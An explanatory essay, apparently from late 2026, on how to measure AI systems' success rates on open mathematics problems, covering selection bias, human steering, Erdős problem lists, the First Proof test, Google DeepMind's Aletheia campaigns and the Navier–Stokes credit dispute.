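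Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas in the first session, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (other instances of Claude, each working on part of the task), which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2% but did not prove the hypothesis.

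The 650 ideas were steps within one session, not 650 failed attempts, so Anthropic's report covers two attempts at most. Another company could count the same work as one attempt, since the second session continued the first. Counts of attempts from different laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories say where one attempt ends and the next begins.

Anthropic disclosed far more here than OpenAI did about its successes, but Anthropic's report was still subject to selection. Anthropic published it because the failure produced a striking by-product. If Claude had produced nothing in the second session, Anthropic would probably not have disclosed the 650 ideas.

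The failure was also soon out of date. djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that on 20 November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Liu describes the proof as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. "Claude tried the Riemann hypothesis and could not prove it" was accurate in August, but by the end of November it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a description of current systems, so a record of failure is useful only if it includes the date, the model and the budget.

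### Whether one success is enough

A success doesn't expire in this way, which is one reason to think that denominators matter little in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results like the unit distance disproof as "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one object of some kind exists, but not how many. Likewise, one correct AI solution to a famous problem refutes the claim that AI can't solve famous problems, however many other attempts fail.

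Scientific American reported early in 2026 that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". The unit distance disproof showed within months that AI could solve one, and it would have shown this even if OpenAI had listed a thousand other problems that the model couldn't solve.

A theorem is also just as useful however many failures came before it. Human mathematicians don't publish their failures either, and journals don't ask them how many other conjectures they worked on that year, so it may seem unfair to ask a company how many other problems it tried.

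These are good arguments, and they settle the question "can it?" except for what "it" refers to. If people supplied some of the ideas, the success shows what a model and those people can do together, and the dispute over the Navier–Stokes result shows how contentious dividing the credit can become. For this reason, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics that Tao co-wrote, propose that evaluators judge the whole workflow, including the model, its tools, the resources it used and what people did. They also say that the cases they review are not an estimate of how often AI research succeeds across the field.

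One success shows only that a system's success rate is above zero. The amount of work needed to get each correct proof depends on who has to check the output. A laboratory that can check proofs in Lean may find a system well worth using even if 49 in 50 of its proofs are wrong, because rejecting them takes very little effort. If the proofs are in ordinary English and each takes a mathematician a week to referee, the same success rate would mean about a year of refereeing for each correct proof, which would make the system close to useless to her.

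The comparison with human practice is harder to assess. Mathematicians' failed attempts also go unreported, but their time limits how many they can make. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, and no mathematician can work on a problem for more than a few decades, so readers have a rough upper limit on the effort behind a human proof. They have no such limit for AI, because a company can run one model on thousands of problems in the same week and its announcement would look the same as if it had run the model on ten.

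People also tend to choose problems they think they have a chance of solving. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they would expect to waste their time. AI systems often go through whole lists, including problems that no sensible person would take on, and this lowers their success rate. Nobody knows what share of the open problems on a list a good mathematician could solve with a day for each, but it is presumably tiny. So a low success rate for AI is not evidence that AI is worse than people, and companies have less to fear from publishing one than they may think.

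### The Erdős lists

Lists of problems seem to make up for what the companies don't disclose, because a list has a known length. The best known is a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023. Epoch AI reports that it held 1,217 problems by late summer 2026, a little over half of them unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve the more obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones to mark the limits of mathematical knowledge.

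The list is a poor denominator for several reasons, one of which is that some problems listed as "open" had already been solved. In practice, "open" has meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems on the site that were already solved in the literature. Liu describes another case from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. One of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

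Bloom also kept adding problems to the list, so the number still open is a poor measure of progress. It was above 600 in January 2026 and again in late summer, even though people and AI systems had solved problems in between. Problems were already coming off the open list before the rush of AI work that followed OpenAI's October announcement. Quanta Magazine counted 111 that moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and the website change only recorded that someone had rediscovered or verified the solution.

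Tao set up a community wiki to track AI contributions. It sorts them by type, separating literature retrieval from new solutions, and its entries also provide useful evidence of how much people helped. The wiki includes a warning about selection bias, since people add an entry only when an AI tool has contributed something.

Early in 2026, Scientific American, citing Tao's page, reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October, several times the earlier monthly pace. Most of the 100 came from literature searches, so the total without the breakdown by category greatly overstates how often AI systems were proving new theorems. Some of the increase must also have come from far more people looking at the problems, with and without AI.

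Tao observed around this time that the new solutions on the wiki tended to be easier or less novel the more an AI system had done by itself. The fully autonomous solutions were mostly short and used standard techniques, and people later found very similar published results for many of them. Because this pattern was drawn only from successes, it could describe the problems on which AI did well but not how often it failed on harder ones.

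### A log that includes failures

Some of the failures missing from the wiki are in the public database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up. In January 2026, Tao drew a success rate of one to two per cent from this database. It was one of the first success rates for research mathematics based on failures as well as successes.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* covered the database together with a new success. Neel Somani had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory, and Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The database showed that the same generation of models failed on about 98 or 99 problems out of 100. Without that figure, the success would have suggested a system that was starting to solve Erdős problems routinely.

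The number of successes was also uncertain. Earlier proofs related to problem 281 existed and may have influenced the model, although Tao found its proof "rather different" from them. Since even the clearest success of the time needed this qualification, people could reasonably have disagreed about several others. When there are only a handful of successes, reclassifying two or three as literature retrieval can halve the success rate.

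Later evidence points to much higher rates than the earlier figure of one to two per cent, though on different problems. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372. OpenAI therefore reported some result on about 9% of the problems it tried and a full solution to about 6%.

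The three- or sixfold rise in the success rate between January and October doesn't measure how much AI improved, because the problems differed in difficulty. OpenAI's list consisted of what Leech and colleagues call major open problems, whereas the January successes were overwhelmingly near the easy end of the Erdős list. A model that solves 6% of major problems could be far more than six times as capable as one that solves 1% of a list with many neglected problems. To measure the change, someone would have to run both models on the same problems with the same budget.

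### Counting the literature

A third approach is to count the AI use disclosed in mathematics papers instead of relying on announcements and lists. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They used the language model GPT-5.6 Terra to extract any disclosures about AI use from each paper. In 1,712 papers, AI had made a substantive contribution, such as constructing part of a proof, as opposed to polishing the English.

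These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. The language model labelled 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. A reader could mistake the 71% for AI's success rate.

Jin and colleagues caution that the survey's 71% is not the success rate across all attempts. Failed attempts rarely lead to papers, so most of them are not among the 717. Under the formula for selective reporting, the survey would still find 71% solved if only 2% of attempts succeeded and mathematicians were about 120 times as likely to write a paper after a success as after a failure. That ratio does not seem far-fetched.

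The 510 is also not a count of open problems that AI solved. The labels come from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics for the survey. The 50 oldest problems that the language model marked as resolved include the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which dates from the 1950s. The papers behind these two entries both used Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, so they probably formalized the known proofs. The Erdős–Szemerédi sum-product conjecture appears twice among the 50, from two papers.

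The term "open problem" can also describe a recent or little-known problem. Only 329 of the 717 records give the year the problem was posed. Of these, 92 were posed before 2000 and 36 in 2026, so AI may have solved some of the 36 within months of their being posed.

The survey is better as a measure of how many people use AI. The share of mathematics papers with a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August, and the number of such papers rose from 73 to 632. This growth matters for interpreting every list of AI successes, because even if the models had not improved and users had kept the same success rate, the number of solved problems would have risen nearly ninefold. The models did improve, but a rising count of solutions doesn't show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from more people using them. The survey figures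 are also lower bounds, because they leave out papers that used AI without disclosing it.

### A list fixed by fame

djbinder's analysis, posted on 2 December 2026, avoids many of these problems by deciding which problems count before looking at which ones AI solved. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, either by AI systems or by people with AI assistance. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

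The list does not depend on which problems get solved, so 32 out of 100 is a real proportion. No company could raise it by announcing ten easy solutions and not reporting failures, because easy problems are not on the list and the unsolved famous ones stay in the denominator. The list also allows a fair comparison with human practice, which announcements can't. Over the 34 years to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year on average, and their failed attempts were as hard to see as those of the AI companies. The rate over the last six months is about 70 times as high.

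The analysis also gives better evidence on whether AI mostly finds counterexamples and leaves real proofs to people, as many suspect. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the survey by Jin and colleagues, disproofs were 35% of the fully resolved records. The difference may come from the choice of problems, since the arXiv papers cover whatever people happened to try and write up, including many small conjectures that a single example can disprove.

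Other complete lists are possible on a smaller scale. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and mathematicians had long wanted to know for which sizes one exists. Liu reports that on 12 August Alpöge and two collaborators announced matrices, found with help from Claude, for all twelve missing sizes below 2,000. The problem itself set the denominator at twelve, so the problem-level rate of 100% can be calculated without asking which other sizes they tried.

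Neither count includes attempts. The 32 solutions also combine results from different systems, because a problem counts as resolved if any system at any company solved it, with any amount of human help. No single model solved all 32, and someone with access to only one should expect to solve fewer. The effort behind each solution also varied widely. By OpenAI's own figures, its ten August results cost about $200 each in tokens, while its work on the Navier–Stokes equations used a large swarm of agents. Some of the 32 may have been solved together, since one strong argument can settle several related conjectures.

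The other 68 problems are even harder to interpret. AI companies have good reason to try the most famous problems in mathematics, so the 68 probably include some that every leading model has repeatedly failed to solve. Others may have had one cursory attempt, or none, because they are awkward to state or because nobody at an AI lab was interested in them. djbinder's count lists all of them as unresolved, so a mathematician working on one can't tell from it whether a strong model has ever tried her problem.

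## How much people steered the result

djbinder's count allows any amount of human help, so someone with the same models but not the same people may do much worse. The effect of human steering depends on where it happens.

| What people do | Does it raise the measured rate? | Does it hide attempts? | Whose ability does the result measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem likely to yield | Yes | Only if they tried other problems first | The model's, on problems that someone thought promising |
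| Restate the problem | Yes, if the original wording was unclear | Yes, if they omit failures on earlier wordings | The model's and that of whoever worked out the question |
| Give a hint or an easier warm-up problem | Yes | Yes, if they omit the failed run without it | The model's and the helper's |
| Decide when to continue | Yes, for the problem-level rate | Yes, if they report several sessions as one | Mostly the model's, with a larger budget |
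| Pick among outputs | Yes | Yes | The model's and the picker's |
| Repair the write-up | Yes, if the raw proof would have failed review | Rarely | The model's ideas and a person's exposition |

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and academics. In one, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on optimization and asked it to improve the main theorem, which held for step sizes up to 1/*L* (*L* limits how fast the slope of the function can change). The model proved the theorem for steps up to 1.5/*L*. Bubeck already knew that an improvement existed, because the paper's second version had reached the best possible value, 1.75/*L*. A mathematician with a new theorem doesn't have that information. But Bubeck says that this was the first paper he tried, a detail that most reports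 of this kind omit.

The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked the same model for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca opened a new session and asked about the simpler case of flat space, which the model got right. He then repeated the original question word for word, and the model answered correctly after 18 minutes. Lupsasca had already worked out the symmetries, so he knew the first answer was wrong and could choose a suitable warm-up. Someone working on an open question might have believed the first answer.

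The human work of restating a problem is easy to overlook. Tao wrote that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on an initial attempt. He also wrote that the solution was "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the proof, describes the problem as "fully resolved autonomously by AI".

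### First Proof's first batch

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test, in February 2026, what AI systems could do without an expert's help. The mathematicians took the ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one, with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not put the answers online. Anyone could enter. The rules barred people from supplying any mathematical idea or helping the system isolate the core of a problem.

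Nobody checked that participants followed the rules. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not require them. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes the more formal test that followed, confirms that the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded solutions in the earlier round.

Abouzaid and colleagues provided a rough baseline by testing about 20 questions on public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro before choosing the final ten. With one attempt per question and no follow-up, the best models struggled with many of the final ten. The team expected to get better answers by interacting with the models, but chose not to. They also kept only questions that the models could restate correctly from a one-page description, so the test left out some of the misunderstandings that users encounter in practice.

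OpenAI's entry involved much more interaction. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff ran an internal model with "limited human supervision". They sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to submit. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

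The model was also still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it solved problems 9 and 10 early on, and that later versions solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. The entry therefore combines results from several versions of the model, each of which made an unstated number of attempts.

OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was also probably correct, but changed its view because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. That left five proofs in which it had high confidence (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and several others under review. The problem 2 proof had passed OpenAI's own selection, so a claim of "likely correct" from the team that ran the model needs outside checking.

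Google DeepMind's entry came from Aletheia, a research agent that generates proofs and checks them before returning an answer. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that they pasted in the problems unchanged and sent the outputs through a checking prompt written in advance. Nobody intervened while the system produced its solutions. The team didn't ask it to clarify steps they couldn't follow.

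People chose which solutions to present. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models, and used its own expertise to name a preferred solution for each problem. Most of the experts it consulted judged the preferred solutions correct for six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). The experts disagreed only on problem 8, where five of seven accepted the proof.

The score of six out of ten is a *union score*, the number of problems that at least one of several systems solved. One version of Aletheia solved four of the ten problems and the other solved five. That makes nine correct solutions in 20 attempts, a single-attempt rate of 45%, compared with a problem-level rate of 60%. Both versions returned nothing for the other four problems, so a user would have had to read 12 proofs, nine of them correct. A score out of ten does not show this ratio, which is good for a mathematician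 with little time to check proofs.

Feng and colleagues think picking could be a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. They note that their study does not represent all of Google's work on First Proof, so the company may have made other attempts. They describe one in which two researchers solved problem 10 by sampling outputs from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model and combining the best parts. This took far less computation than Aletheia's run, which suggests that human judgement can replace a good deal of computing.

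Only problems 5, 9 and 10 are on both companies' lists. Together, the companies had at least partial solutions to eight problems, while the public had solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The gap could be due to stronger unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Some outside entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

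The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI believes it can now handle challenges like these with a simple prompting strategy. Rerunning the same ten questions would provide only weak evidence for that claim, because the answers have been online since 13 February.

### One exchange, step by step

A transcript can show what the person and the model each contributed. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used GPT-5 Pro on Erdős problem 848, and Bubeck and colleagues published the prompt, parts of the reply and a link to the whole conversation.

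The problem concerns sets of whole numbers up to some large *N*. For any *a* and *b* in the set, including *a* = *b*, the number *ab* + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is divisible by 25. They make up 4% of all numbers, and Erdős asked whether any larger set is possible.

The first step came from a person, Wouter van Doorn, who had pointed out on the Erdős problems website that taking *a* = *b* restricts the set, since *a*² + 1 must be divisible by the square of a prime. This limits the set to at most about 10.5% of all numbers.

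Sawhney based his prompt on a comment by Stijn Cambie on the same website. Besides stating the problem, he wrote that he suspected the counting could be done more efficiently, identified an overcount involving the primes 5 and 13, and proposed a "stability-style analysis" to control it. He then asked for a proof along these lines.

The model produced the key idea after working for 21 minutes. Suppose the set contains a number *b* whose remainder when divided by 25 is neither 7 nor 18, the two remainders that work. If another number *a* in the set has remainder 7 or 18, then 25 cannot divide *ab* + 1, so the square of some other prime must, which is much rarer. One such *b* therefore restricts all the other numbers, and the set can contain at most about 5.5% of all numbers.

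That is still above 4%, so it doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 tried to go further but made numerous errors. People noticed that if *b* is even, then *ab* + 1 is odd and 4 cannot divide it either, which lowers the limit to about 3.8%. A set with an even stray number is therefore too small to be the largest. People also handled the odd stray numbers case by case and wrote the final proof. Sawhney and his co-author Mark Sellke describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

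This would count as a success on a list of Erdős problems solved with AI help, but as a failure on a test that required a complete proof from the model. Sawhney also had to see that the idea was sound although the calculations around it were wrong, and a user without his training might have discarded the whole reply.

### A solution from a single prompt

Erdős problem 1196 was solved in April 2026 with much less human help. It concerns *primitive* sets, in which no number divides another. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers in such a set are large, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in the set is at most slightly more than 1. Before the solution, the best upper bound anyone had proved was about 1.399.

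Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in one prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the solution took about 80 minutes and the write-up another 30. Price did not know the problem's history, so he could hardly have supplied the idea. According to Nature, people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability, but GPT solved it in its original form.

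People still contributed after the run. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman said that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it, which made it easier to judge and use, but the main idea was already in the model's output.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, developed the idea into a general method. They stated the AI's part theorem by theorem, which shows differences that a single label such as "AI-assisted" would have hidden. Autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of problem 1196 and of a related one, 1217. For a new proof of a third problem, 164, people supplied the central construction and suggested two of the lemmas. The human authors wrote and checked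 all the final proofs.

Price told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes", giving them to the AI to see what came out. Neither he nor anyone else has said how many problems he had tried.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem involved a vast amount of autonomous work and many human decisions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

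OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They then ran an internal model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other important problems. Staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some aimed at a proof that flows stay smooth and others at a disproof. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

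OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

People chose the problems, supplied variants and a warm-up, and decided where to continue. OpenAI does not report giving the agents any mathematical ideas of its own, and the Euler solution came from the same system. But giving the model only the official problem statement would be a different experiment.

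These decisions also make it hard to calculate a success rate. Counting one success among the six open Millennium problems would treat the other five as failures, although OpenAI took agents away from them partway through. OpenAI did report using about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

The dispute is about whether some of the steering came from outside OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, and they had an unpublished solution to the version of the Euler question with an outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes Buckmaster's public statement about the dispute. He said that OpenAI staff first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that in the same conversation he learned about the team,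 the easier problems and the enormous amount of computation.

Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force. Very few people were pursuing that approach, and he did not think a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

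OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result has no outside force. It also acknowledges that the pair had the first result on the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

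The choice of route is weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI gave its agents every version of the question, including those that allow a force, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published work on this approach, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also stressed that the solution's strategy is closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested.

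The rumour mattered even if no mathematics leaked, because it led OpenAI to make the attempt that week. A dated log of prompts would show which hints people gave and when, but not what the model had learned in training, so it would not settle the question about the drafts.

### Why autonomous solutions looked simpler

Tao observed in January that the more autonomous solutions tended to be simpler. The Decoder reports that he saw a selection effect in this, since autonomous systems are easy to run on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions, while mathematicians spend their time on problems they already consider difficult. The pattern may also partly reflect people's help in making hard problems solvable.

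The pattern would appear even if human help made no difference. Suppose a system solves 10% of easy problems and 1% of hard ones, with or without help. Working alone on 500 easy problems and 100 hard ones, it solves about 50 easy ones and one hard one. Mathematicians then work with it on 200 other hard problems and solve two. Nearly all the autonomous solutions are to easy problems and all the assisted ones are to hard problems, although the mathematicians added nothing. To measure how much their help adds, researchers would need to run the system on the same problems with and without them.

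The pattern has also weakened since January. Problem 1196 and the unit distance conjecture were both harder than the problems Tao was describing, and in both cases the model found the main argument without mathematical hints.

### Recording and grading autonomy

First Proof's rule classifies each solution as autonomous or not, but some cases are hard to classify. Feng and colleagues consider a case where a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point and the AI then makes the argument more rigorous. They think this could still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer added no mathematical content. But they point out that it takes an expert to know which step to question.

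Google DeepMind's team uses a *Human–AI Interaction card*, which lists in order what people gave the system and what it returned, and links to the raw text. The card for First Proof has four entries: the problem as originally worded, Aletheia's response, the checking prompt and the final output. It shows that nobody supplied a hint between the problem and the proof.

The card records the interaction without grading it, and it covers only part of the steering. It leaves out the team's choice between the two versions of Aletheia because that came after the last entry. A card for Price's solution would be just as short and would leave out the other problems he had tried.

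In his chapter of the GPT-5 collection, Timothy Gowers offers a way to grade ideas, based on when he would expect to be a joint author of a student's paper. He would expect joint authorship if he had struggled with the problem and found an idea that needed more than standard expertise, but not if he had only offered a helpful idea that came more naturally to him than to the student. As of November 2025, no model had met this test in his own work. Applying the test to someone else's transcript requires deciding which ideas needed only standard expertise, and two experts could reasonably disagree.

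## Campaigns that state how many problems were tried

Even a complete transcript covers only the problem that someone chose to write about. In a *campaign*, one team runs an AI system on a long list of problems and states how many there were, so the count includes failures that nobody describes. Google DeepMind published two campaigns on Erdős problems in 2026, and OpenAI published a much larger one on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Readers can calculate a success rate for all three, but the rate varies several-fold depending on what counts as a success and what counts as a problem.

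### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the count at every stage. Aletheia's verifier, an AI that checks proofs written in ordinary language, judged 212 responses potentially correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these as right or wrong and the other 12 as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

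| Stage | Responses | Share of the 700 problems | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the verifier | 212 | 30.3% | |
| Received a clear grade | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Wrong | 137 | 19.6% | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
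| New, and settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The headline "AI correctly answers 63 open Erdős problems" would have been defensible but very misleading, because 50 of Aletheia's 63 answers were valid but mathematically meaningless. They addressed a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own papers had left out a condition, making the problem too easy. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a term that has several accepted meanings, because the team had not given it the definitions listed on Bloom's site. With those definitions in the prompt, Aletheia would have tried more of the problems Erdős intended and might have solved some of them.

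Problem 75 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a solution answers the intended problem. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem as worded on the website, which had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős's own wording was flawed and that he had intended something else.

Aletheia returned no correct answer for about 625 of the problems, and for 137 of these, or 22%, its verifier passed a wrong answer. A mathematician checking everything that passed would have had to read about 16 responses for each one that correctly answered the intended question.

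No output passed the verifier for the other 488 problems, and the team had too few mathematicians to check outputs for every problem. It is fair to count these 488 as failures for Aletheia as a complete system. But the verifier may have rejected some correct proofs, so the underlying model could have a higher success rate. If the rejected outputs were no more likely to be correct than those that passed, that rate lies between 1.9% and 6.5%. The first-round graders could also have discarded correct proofs, since most were not specialists in the relevant areas and they worked quickly to narrow the outputs to 27 candidates for the experts.

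### Solved problems on a list of open ones

Only five of Aletheia's 13 solutions appear to be new, and three of those answer one part of a problem with several parts. For another five, Aletheia found a solution already in print, which is literature retrieval. For the other three, it produced its own proof, but the team later found an older solution. The 1.9% obtained by dividing 13 by 700 is therefore higher than the rate at which Aletheia proves open problems.

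Aletheia therefore produced eight proofs of its own (1.1%), of which five were new (0.7%). The first rate better indicates how often it can find a proof, and the second how often it adds something to mathematics. Feng and colleagues looked through Aletheia's reasoning logs and concluded that it had not taken the three rediscovered proofs directly from the published ones. However, it could have absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

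The trouble arises because "open" is a database label, and some problems that carry it have already been solved. These mislabelled problems hardly affect the denominator. Removing the eight known cases leaves 692 problems, and five out of 692 is still 0.7%. If another 100 problems on the list had forgotten solutions, the rate would rise only to 0.8%. The numerator is much more sensitive, because the mislabelled problems were about 1% of the list but more than 60% of the apparent successes. This is to be expected, since a problem that someone has already solved, perhaps without noticing, is likely to be easier than the rest. Problem 1089, for instance, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without knowing that it answered Erdős's question.

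Counts of new solutions also tend to shrink. The team's count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five as people searched the literature and checked what each problem meant. The literature search took longer than checking the proofs. Feng and colleagues describe even the final classification as an upper bound on novelty. The counts announced by other teams had already shrunk in the same way.

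Liu later wrote that Aletheia autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in the study, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about translating research proofs into Lean, also gives four. Neither explains the difference from the original paper's count of five. They may leave out problem 652, which other people had independently solved before Google DeepMind published, or someone may since have found an older solution to one of the five. Counting four instead of five lowers the rate only from 0.7% to 0.6%, but counting only problems that Aletheia settled completely would lower it to 0.3%.

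These rates are weak evidence about hard problems. The team's experts thought that none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a graduate student exercise. They thought the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The most interesting was problem 1051, about when a certain infinite sum must be irrational, which mathematicians and AI later generalised in a research paper. So the 0.7% may mainly reflect how many neglected, easy problems were left on the website in December 2025.

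On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published these figures. They point out that people who argue that AI speeds up mathematics usually present only the cases where it saved time, and omit the hours mathematicians spend on wrong proofs and searching for earlier solutions.

### Statements or problems

Requiring a formal proof removes the 137 wrong answers, but it doesn't determine what to count. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*) ran a Google DeepMind agent on all 353 Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures, a public repository. People had already written these statements in Lean.

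The agent starts from a Lean file containing the statement and a placeholder for the proof. Copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file, and after each edit Lean reports any errors, which guide the next edit. The agent can also send smaller steps to AlphaProof, a system trained to prove competition problems in Lean. The agent keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look. The team stopped the search on a statement after 3,000 *episodes*, where an episode is one session of reasoning and editing by one copy of the model.

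The agent proved or disproved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. In their abstract, Tsoukalas and colleagues describe these as nine of 353 "open Erdős problems", but one problem can produce several formal statements. Problems 12 and 741 each account for two of the nine, so the nine belong to seven numbered problems.

Two of the nine statements are variants of problems 26 and 138. Erdős never posed the variant of problem 26. Without the two variants, seven statements from five problems remain.

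Two more statements, problem 125 and part (i) of problem 741, had to be reworded. Both concern the *density* of a set of whole numbers, the share of all whole numbers that it contains in the long run. For some sets this share never settles, so mathematicians distinguish the lower density, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, from the upper density, the highest. The agent first found proofs for the ordinary meaning of density. The problems were then reworded to specify lower density in one and upper density in the other, and the agent solved those versions too. It deserves credit for both, although it had two chances at each. Excluding these two leaves five statements, from problems 12, 152, 741 and 846.

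| What counts as a success | Statements | Share of the 353 statements | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent solved | 9 | 2.5% | 7 |
| Leaving out variants | 7 | 2.0% | 5 |
| Also leaving out reworded statements | 5 | 1.4% | 4 |

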